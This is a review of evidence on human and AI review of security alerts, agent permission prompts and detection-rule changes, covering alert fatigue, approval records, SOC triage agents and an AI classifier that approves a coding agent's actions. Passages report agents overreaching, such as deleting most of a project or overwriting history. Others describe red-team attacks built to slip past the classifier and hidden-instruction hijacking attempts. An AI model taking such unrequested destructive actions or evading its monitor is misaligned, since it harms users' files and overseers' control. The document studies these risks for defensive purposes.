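Averaged over the alarms, people answered correctly 75% of the time in the group with 50% false alarms and 76% of the time in the group with 86%. More false alarms did not make people less accurate overall, but they would still make escalations less useful. If people judge both real and false alarms correctly 75% of the time, three-quarters of the first group's escalations would concern real attacks. In the second group only a third would, because people would wrongly escalate a quarter of a much larger share of false alarms.

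The overall averages combine missed attacks with needless escalations. Each person in the second group had only seven real alarms, so the average mostly reflects how people handled false alarms, and a change in the share of attacks missed would barely affect it.

Yan's experiment included a similar comparison. Some participants reviewed all 18 actions, of which seven (39%) went too far. For another group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and sent participants the other ten, which included all seven that went too far, so 70% of their prompts deserved a refusal. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by those who saw all 18. Chance could explain the difference, but there is no sign that removing needless prompts improved people's decisions.

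These results do not contradict the search experiments. Most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues classed as rare had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and the shift was larger when the gap in frequency was larger. Real alarms made up 14% of cases in the harder version of the login task, and bad actions were even more common in Yan's experiment. Both experiments also took a typical participant roughly 15 minutes or less, so neither is evidence of how months of false alarms affect people's trust in a system. Removing needless flags will save a company's reviewers time, but there is little experimental evidence that it will improve their judgment of the flags that remain.

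### Confidence scores and clean test results

A reviewer usually sees a rule alongside test results and perhaps a confidence score. Chowdhury and Tanvir appear to have tested such displays. They compared a screen with no score, one with a raw score, and one with a corrected score and a recommendation based on the consequences of each error. They report in their abstract that badly matched confidence displays significantly increase missed attacks.

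But no person took part. The experiment simulated an analyst who applied a fixed threshold with each screen, escalating alerts scored at 50% or more with the first, 70% or more with the second, and 9.1% or more with the third, as that screen recommended. The table shows the results for one of the two detection models.

| Simulated screen | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23,693 | 12,959 |
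| Raw score | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Corrected score and recommendation | 2,286 | 20,396 |

Any program that escalates at lower scores will miss fewer attacks and raise more false alarms, so the pattern follows from the thresholds that Chowdhury and Tanvir chose. When they ran the simulation with the other detection model, showing the raw score had a slightly lower total cost than showing no score. They also designed a trial in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with all three screens, but left it for future work. The study is useful for choosing a threshold, but it has no evidence about how people react to a display.

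*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a task closer to rule review than any of the others. Thirty-six participants aged 19 to 35 each completed six short programming tasks. In each, a coding agent wrote a function to meet a written specification, and the participant could read the code, try it out, question the agent and run ready-made checks.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

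Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on those where they resolved it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Four of the six tasks had a fault. Rushing through prompts, the rarity of faults and a long run of repeated approvals are therefore not plausible explanations for the misses.

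The clean test result is a more plausible explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 other people, several of whom described checking only whether the finished program worked. However, no group in the experiment judged the same code without the checks, so the experiment cannot show how many faults people would have found without a passing result. The tasks with visible failures cannot replace such a group, because participants had to get a passing result before moving on and the comment identified what was wrong.

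An engineer reading a rule that has passed every automated test is in a similar position. This finding should therefore transfer better than the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, although the participants had no production system to protect and only seven considered themselves advanced programmers.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left the hidden fault in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would do little to identify bad approvals. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 3.5 when they missed the fault and 4.1 when they caught it.

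A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the result is uncertain. Across all tasks, participants caught 39% of hidden faults before a visible failure and 40% after.

Seeing the results of their own work may have helped participants more. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had really performed, and the catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice with the tasks could account for some of the rise. Feedback can have different effects depending on what it shows. In the search experiments, answer-by-answer feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there, while these participants mostly learned that they had missed a fault.

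Skill also mattered, though the groups were small. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Catch rates varied even more by fault, from 8% to 75% across the tasks. A company that includes catch rates in the cost calculation would therefore need separate rates for different faults, such as blocking customers who want their own data and missing an attack in new wording. The reviewers who are best at finding one fault may not be best at finding the other.

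## Approval records, surveys and interviews from working reviewers

Approval records cannot give a catch rate, but they cover months of decisions by people who, unlike Anthropic's paid testers, had something at stake. Some records show how people change rules as well as how they answer prompts.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The rate would be high even if everyone read every prompt, because most commands are harmless, so it is weak evidence for the company's view that many people click through by reflex. Suppose 5 prompts in 1,000 deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five and approves 99.5%. A worse reviewer who misses all five but refuses 30 harmless commands as a matter of taste approves 97%. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention.

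Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so people who approve nearly every command are evidently willing to reject other things. Rejecting a plan often isn't a judgment about safety, though. Users may just want a different design, and they lose little by rejecting a plan because the agent can draft another. A larger share of plans than of commands may also deserve rejection, and neither figure shows whether people rejected the right ones.

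The contrast may still apply to rule review, because a proposed rule can resemble a command prompt if it is a long text pattern that appears while an engineer is doing something else, or a plan if it is a page in ordinary language about which customers the rule would turn away. Even with such a page, a rule reviewer may not know the customers, whereas a programmer reading a plan knows the project.

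Claude Code users can also stop the prompts by writing standing permissions, which are rule changes that loosen the defence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can also delete files. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a permission wrote one with practically no limit.

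Participants in Yan's experiment were far more cautious and mostly chose "ask". But they set their rules before answering any prompts, while developers using Claude Code can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Developers' weariness with prompts would explain the difference, but so might the participants' lack of a software background.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, so the 97% figure leaves out many of the people most likely to approve everything.

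Anthropic's records of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged come closer to measuring harm. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where the auto-mode classifier decided. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage would fall without any gain in safety. Users also chose their own mode, and may have done so to suit the task.

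### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Approval records are more informative when they follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Each had reviewed at least ten proposed changes, and they wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

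| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, the reviewers commented without deciding either way. Approval rose less between the full first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

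The median time between the opening of a proposed change and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. This is mostly waiting time, so a reviewer with a growing backlog could spend one minute on each change and still produce the same figures.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Reviewers might have become more lenient towards all code, so the team collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human work and 30.7% of the agents' work. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. General leniency would have raised both. The later changes were not smaller, either. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by roughly nine or ten points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, so an improvement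 in one product would not account for the trend. (It fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, but only ten reviewers contributed to that figure.)

Yu and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers to test whether approval rose with the number of reviews completed or with the calendar date. Approval rose with the number of reviews. This evidence is limited because review count and date rise together for each reviewer, and the median reviewer in the study wrote only 17 reviews.

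The main rival explanation is that the agents' code got better. The four agents that the researchers analysed separately all received updates during 2025, and the study has no measure of code quality. Better code from agents would raise their approval rates but not those for people, which is the pattern in the data. The researchers lean towards habituation because comments became rarer, especially among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better, and less to explain when they approve than when they object. To settle the matter, somebody would have to check a sample of early and late approvals for faults.

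The setting resembles Amazon's, where engineers read machine-written rules in a code-review tool. A similar drift there would not be surprising, but it would be a problem only if the approval rate had risen faster than the rules had improved.

### Exclusions that stay in force

The public history of a rule collection records real decisions to change security rules, although people, not an AI system, proposed the changes. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of SigmaHQ, an open collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can loosen it by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alarm.

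One rule flags programs that access the part of Windows memory where attackers look for passwords. In November 2021 a maintainer exempted a standard Windows program from this rule, noting that the program had been causing false alarms. The only change to the file was one added line. A reviewer could approve such a change in seconds, and would probably be right to do so.

Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. (The counts come from software, which agreed fairly well with hand labelling: 83% of the exclusions it identified were real, and it found 91% of those that the labellers had marked.)

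An exclusion may last for years because it is still justified, as when it covers a legitimate backup program. It is more worrying that exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique as they did where other rules also covered the technique. If maintainers had revisited the riskiest exclusions first, those should have disappeared sooner. Many exclusions would also be easy to exploit. By choosing a suitable filename, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on a file's name or location.

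Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions build up because someone has the task of adding them when noise appears, but no one has the task of removing them, which requires knowing why they were added. Bad exclusions are also hard to notice, because customers complain about a rule that blocks them, while a missing alert gives nobody a reason to look. Designs that apply changes first and rely on people to reverse the mistakes are therefore riskier for changes that loosen rules than for changes that tighten them.

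The collection is public, and organisations that use its rules can add their own exclusions. Its history does not show how many they add or how often attackers use the gaps.

### Repeated reminders in clinics

Medical software interrupts doctors with alerts and records how they respond. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed these records for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as a vaccination that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

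The researchers examined whether alert fatigue came from overload, with clinicians receiving too many uninformative alerts, or from each alert losing its effect as clinicians got used to it. The records fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference. This suggests that a reviewer's total workload matters less than how many flags arrive together and how many are repeats.

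Only six new reminders had enough data to test whether people got used to them, and acceptance did not consistently decline. It clearly fell only for a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated as the season went on.

These are comparisons between clinicians, so unmeasured differences in their patients or habits could explain the results. Nobody judged which refusals were correct. Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are appropriate because the clinician has information that the software lacks.

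Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient in the same year if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A defence system that keeps revising a refused rule could create similar repeats. A reviewer who refused the first version might refuse a later one out of habit, even if the revision had fixed the fault.

In a clinic, a hurried click dismisses a warning, while in Claude Code it grants a permission. In rule review, it might put a harmful rule into force or close a notice about a missing rule, depending on what the reviewer is asked.

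### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in Britain. The title comes from a lead analyst at a British monitoring company, who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

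In the interviews, analysts used the term for two different things. Sometimes a tool raises an alarm when nothing relevant has happened. More often, according to the analysts, the alarm is technically correct but has an innocent explanation; one analyst called this a benign trigger. One monitoring company had a customer that sold furniture listed as a "drop table". The same words are a database command for deleting a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it also detected real attacks.

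This distinction may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a significant problem. Someone who regards the furniture alarm as correct will report fewer false positives than a colleague who has to close it every day.

The same ambiguity affects the precision of rule-change flags. A validator might flag a rule that blocks every message from one country, and the reviewer might approve the rule because the company has no customers there. The flag correctly identified a sweeping rule, but a person had to supply the fact that made it acceptable. Two companies with identical flags could report very different precision if only one counted such flags as needless.

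Logs partly support the analysts' account. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from a working operations centre between 2018 and 2022. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's summary of the results, the centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 49% were benign triggers. Most of the rest were presumably failed attacks, since true attacks made up only the 0.01% mentioned earlier. Benign triggers were therefore very common, but not close to 99% of alerts. The site was a university supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users, according to Yang (2024), so a company's mix of alerts could well differ.

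People at companies that monitor other organisations' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on more alarms than necessary because they feared looking incompetent or being fined. A vendor that sends rule-change flags to its customers would have a similar reason to send too many.

Analysts can also reach the right decision for the wrong reason. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at a European operations centre six cases drawn from its own alarms. The analysts had to decide whether each was a real security problem and explain why. They decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Judging by the descriptions, four of the six cases were harmless, so answering "false alarm" every time would have scored about 67%. Neither expertise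 nor confidence predicted how accurate an analyst's explanations were.

A wrong explanation for a single alarm may do no damage, but it matters much more when the analyst goes on to change a rule. An analyst who correctly dismisses an alarm caused by a scheduled security scan, but blames a developer's laptop, could write an exclusion for the laptop. The scan would then keep setting off alarms, while the system would miss an intruder on the laptop. The percentages are rough because they come from only 12 analysts at one centre, but a log of approve-and-reject decisions would not show this kind of mistake.

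### Surveys with something to sell

Surveys reach many more people than interviews, but most recent ones about security alerts have a commercial sponsor. ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, and the company published its own account of the results (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). Prophet sells an AI platform for security operations (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*). The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners for Crogl, another security company (BriefGlance, *AI Overload*). Vectra AI, also a security company, surveyed 1,450 professionals (Techzine, *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*).

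| Survey | Respondents | Alerts left uninvestigated or unaddressed |
|---|---|---|
| ViB for Prophet Security | 250 | 28% |
| Ponemon Institute for Crogl | 649 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 63% |

The terms "alert" and "investigation" probably have different meanings in the two surveys. In the Ponemon survey, the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them, or about 1,600. In the Prophet survey, an investigation took 75 minutes on average. At that pace, 1,600 investigations would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour day. Most organisations are unlikely to have that many analysts, so many of the investigations in the Ponemon survey must have been very brief.

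Answers also depend on what a sponsor asks. Techzine concludes from Vectra's survey that alert fatigue remains widespread despite AI tools. *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), published by the security company Rapid7, reports that 98% of the 500 professionals Omdia surveyed for the company said AI reduces alert fatigue. Fatigue can fall and still be common, so both could be true, but neither survey measured it.

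In the Prophet survey, 57% of organisations using AI to investigate alerts require a person to review every verdict before closing the case. 30% of users said the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's conclusions at least nine times in ten. If the analyst sees the verdict first, though, some of that agreement may be automation bias.

The training organisation SANS runs a longer-established annual survey, also with commercial sponsors, including the security company Horizon3.ai in 2026. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports the answers of 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 senior executives. Practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, but only 14% did so, which suggests that no single problem dominates. Among the executives, 59% said that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping staff, compared with 32% of the practitioners.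 A company should therefore not rely on managers' impressions to judge whether its rule reviewers are coping.

Crowley also found that 70% of respondents used the number of incidents handled as a performance measure. It has been the most widely reported measure for ten years. A reviewer who approves rules without reading them would score very well on this kind of measure.

### Public reports of damaged files

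Some users publicly report what happened after they let an AI agent act unchecked. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from the public issue lists of software projects. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its labels.

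Human review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The user sees the command but not its effect on their files, much as a rule reviewer might see a text pattern but not the customers it would block.

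Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible and fits individual reports, such as one from a user who switched off deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The totals are weaker evidence. The counts for the two problems, 80 and 31, add up to only six more than the 105 reports, so only about six reports involved both. A small overlap would be expected even if the conclusion were right, because people who have turned prompts off no longer see any that could be uninformative. But the counts alone don't show that bad prompts led people to turn them off.

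The 105 reports also do not give a failure rate for human review, because they leave out the successes. Someone who reads a prompt and refuses a dangerous command has no damage to report.

### Comparing what people do with what they report

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Several said that they had read alerts carefully at first and later clicked through them automatically, an effect that Ancker and colleagues looked for but did not find. Some became more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but the automatic clicking tended to return.

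The findings may not contradict each other, because the clinic records measured acceptance and the doctors were describing attention. If a doctor reads an irrelevant alert before rejecting it in January, then rejects it unread in June, the log entry is the same both times. Rejected alerts can also be useful, as some doctors in the interviews dismissed an alert at once but still found it useful as a prompt. Newton and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should ask people about fatigue as well as measure their responses. The interviews were also limited, because the doctors had volunteered for a study of alert fatigue and could not report alerts they had never noticed.

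Approval rates from different settings are also hard to compare. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts, the GitHub reviewers approved 42% of agents' code by the end, and the clinicians accepted 19% of reminders. These figures can't be used to rank the three groups by care, because the share of cases that should have been approved differed between them and is unknown.

Records and self-reports agree most clearly that people who get too many requests change the rules that produce them. Half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing permissions, and SigmaHQ's maintainers added more than five exclusions for each one they removed. In the Prophet survey, 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Some of these changes were surely sensible, but a company that sends its reviewers too many flags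 should expect some reviewers to loosen the limits that generate them. It should review that loosening as it would any other rule change.

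## Trials of ways to reduce the load on reviewers

Overloaded reviewers tend to loosen whatever produces their alerts, which saves time but lets an unknown number of attacks through. Amazon avoids overload by limiting how many flaws RuleForge works on, so some flaws wait longer for a rule. Security companies have also tried letting software settle routine cases, on millions of alerts. The trials concern alerts and single actions, so their results apply best to rule changes when the remedy doesn't depend on having thousands of near-identical cases.

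### Closing routine alerts at Sophos

The security company Sophos monitors other organisations' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that learns which alerts the company's analysts tend to dismiss. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts have recently investigated alerts of the same kind, both for that customer and for all customers. It does the same for the accounts and machines named in the alert. A model turns these rates into a score, and the software closes low-scoring alerts before an analyst sees them.

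Over six months of live use, the software processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36%, which the paper defines as a share of the alerts that deserved investigation. In the researchers' own dataset, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same was true of the live alerts, roughly 5,700 of the 1.9 million closures were wrong. Turcotte and colleagues put the number of wrong closures at less than one a week per customer. In all but two cases, the same incident set off other alerts that the software handled correctly.

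Sophos measures the error rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that the software would have closed. The sample covers every category of alert, so common kinds do not crowd out rare ones. It also provides fresh training data, since Sophos does not train the model on alerts that the software closed.

This check measures agreement with analysts, who make mistakes. The software missed two incidents completely, both because of analysts' wrong labels. If analysts habitually dismiss a certain kind of attack, the software will learn to dismiss it too, and the analyst who receives a sampled case may repeat the error. Sophos relies partly on customers to report such mistakes. The trial also had no comparison group, and the researchers do not report whether analysts judged the remaining alerts better.

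The method needs repeated cases to learn from. Sophos had 1.2 million alerts in about 4,000 categories, whereas a company like Sangfor sees a few new threats a month and drafts each rule for an attack it has not seen before. Past approvals would be a poor guide to such rules, but they might be more useful for recurring changes, such as exclusions for noisy backup programs.

### Agents that look for evidence

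A language-model agent can investigate an unfamiliar alert by searching logs and user records. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. One identifies the kind of case, others gather evidence, and another reaches a verdict. If any line of inquiry finds cause for concern, the system escalates the alert.

In a test on recorded investigations from working operations centres, the system had a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. But it took a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45, and its models had to process 5.7 times as much text.

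The results table has no separate figure for missed attacks, although a system can reduce false alarms simply by dismissing more alerts. The system probably did more than that, because a combined score for catching attacks and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.66 to 0.78. Wei and colleagues also say they calculated the false positive rate from alerts that the system judged harmless, which is puzzling because a mistake among those alerts would be a missed attack, not a false alarm.

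*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five common agent designs and found that their main weakness was missed attacks. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search four days of recorded network activity before dismissing or escalating the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from a staged attack. The best design missed 40.4% of these and the worst missed 70.2%.

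The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found some. Agents made worse decisions when they checked their own work. In one design, self-review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

The researchers' own system, AIDA, requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent analysts 230 alerts, 218 of which were real attacks. It cost about 11 US cents per alert.

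Much of this gain may not need three agents. In a smaller comparison, the first agent working alone did nearly as well with less than a fifth of the text, and chance could explain the difference. The deciding agent overturned 31 proposals, all of them needless escalations, and caught no missed attacks.

Attacks were also unusually common in this sample, at 18% of alerts, compared with about one in 10,000 in the supercomputing centre's records. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that error rate, the centre would get about 117 needless escalations for each real one, although its analysts would still have far fewer alerts to read. AIDA caught 217 of 220 alerts from two common kinds of scanning but only one of the five from rarer activity, which included attempts to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a high average catch rate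 can hide a weakness against rare attacks.

### Easier tests and a worse-than-random ranking

Agents do better when somebody else has already found the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly. According to Tsegai and colleagues, each alert in that benchmark comes with a relevant recording of network traffic. Tsegai and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, so the supplied evidence may not explain the whole gap between the two studies' results. Still, a company that tests an AI reviewer on prepared files may expect too much of it.

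In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) staged 794 cases in test cloud accounts at AWS, based on 129 patterns from past incidents. Their agent recognised 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. They estimate that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. These figures are not directly comparable, because the analysts' come from everyday work under time pressure and the agent's from the staged cases.

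Automated ranking can also do worse than simply counting alerts. *CT0* (2026) reports a test in which a security model ranked 47,064 groups of alerts so that analysts could review the top quarter. That quarter contained only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Picking groups at random would have found about 25%, and ranking them by the number of alerts found 42.4%. The model had little information beyond the type of alert and a rough count. Before paying for a tool that ranks flags, a company should therefore compare it with a crude alternative.

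### A triage policy that must catch every past threat

Of these tests, the closest to rule review is one from the Chinese technology company Baidu, because its software writes the policy it then follows. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) had a language model draft a policy in ordinary language for deciding which alerts to close. The system revised the policy using 100 alerts that analysts had already decided. A policy was fit for use only if it caught every threat among them. If no policy did, the system was designed to return all the alerts to human analysts.

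Chen and colleagues tried this on recorded alerts of four types from a real operations centre, then tested the chosen policies on 150 later alerts of each type. The policies caught every threat for three types. For the fourth type, which concerned suspicious programs, the policies caught an average of only 80.7% of threats, although they had caught all 40 in the earlier alerts.

For two other types, the earlier alerts included only eight or nine threats. A policy that missed 30% of such threats would still catch all eight about 6% of the time, and a system that tries many policies has many chances to find one that does so by luck. The same caution applies to the invented company's validator, with its 20 recorded attacks.

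The strict requirement also limits how much work the software can take over. For alerts about stolen credentials, the policies closed about 90% of the harmless alerts in the earlier set but only 47% in the later one. They still caught every threat, but they left more harmless alerts for analysts to review. The design also calls for checking a sample of closed alerts after deployment and rewriting the policy if the sample contains even one missed threat. The experiments did not include live use.

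### Live accounts from Elastic and Google

Elastic, a software company, uses AI agents in its own operations centre. It reports that the share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% when it gave the agents more context and kept the same model. The added context included the investigation guide for each detection rule, personnel data about the user, and the reasons analysts had given for closing similar cases in the past 30 days. A rule reviewer could benefit from the same kind of record, particularly colleagues' reasons for refusing earlier versions of a rule.

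Elastic's analysts now clear most alerts with one click. If Elastic counts a verdict as correct when an analyst accepts it, the 92% accuracy figure may include wrong verdicts that analysts accepted because of automation bias.

Google's agent works on a larger scale. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, with analysts keeping control of high-impact actions. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* repeats the claim about time saved. These figures are evidence that customers use the agent, but without an error rate they do not establish how well it decides.

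### How auto mode decides

An AI reviewer can also replace the person who approves an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The coding agent may read files and edit those inside its project without a check, but a separate model must approve riskier steps, such as running commands or fetching web pages. This model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning in writing.

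The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the review and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the reviewer. The same precaution would suit rule review, where the model that drafted a rule may also have written a persuasive case for it.

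Anthropic tested the two steps on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The overreach test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

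When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is available to approve actions, the program stops.

Random error should seldom trigger these limits. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to accumulate twenty mistaken blocks. Three blocks in a row are more likely to mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the model keeps misclassifying the same legitimate task, and either is worth a person's time. But the limits count only blocks, so dangerous actions that the model allows don't trigger them.

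A rule-writing system could use a similar limit and send the problem to a person after several refused drafts. The person would need to see the whole history. Otherwise the fallback would be an ordinary prompt, and in Anthropic's experiment people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In the flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity. Anthropic counted harm as serious if the grading model scored it at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting records from a live database.

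The comparison was not randomised, and differences in flagging alone could produce Anthropic's percentages. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each contain serious harm, so the two modes are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then serious harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

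Users chose their own mode, so differences among the users or in their work could also make auto mode's advantage look larger or smaller than it is. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may not be typical. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the reviewing model, it will overlook some of the harm that auto mode allowed.

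A randomised trial would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not. Serious harm is probably rare enough that such a trial would need a very large number of sessions.

### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewing model more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the model again with attacks including some that Anthropic had never had access to.

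On those unseen attacks, the model caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic's changes did more than make the model memorise the shared examples. The new misses are a reason to rerun old attacks after every update to an AI reviewer, as a validator should after a rule change. Apollo designed the attacks to get through, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode errs in ordinary use.

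Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran with no approval checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the models resist hijacking than of how well the reviewer stops it.

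### Whether anyone would notice the AI reviewer's mistakes

The main worry about an AI reviewer is that its errors may go unnoticed. In auto mode, an approved action runs without human confirmation, so people may notice a wrong approval only when it causes visible damage. With a rule change, even the damage can be hard to see, because the only sign of a bad exclusion is a missing alert.

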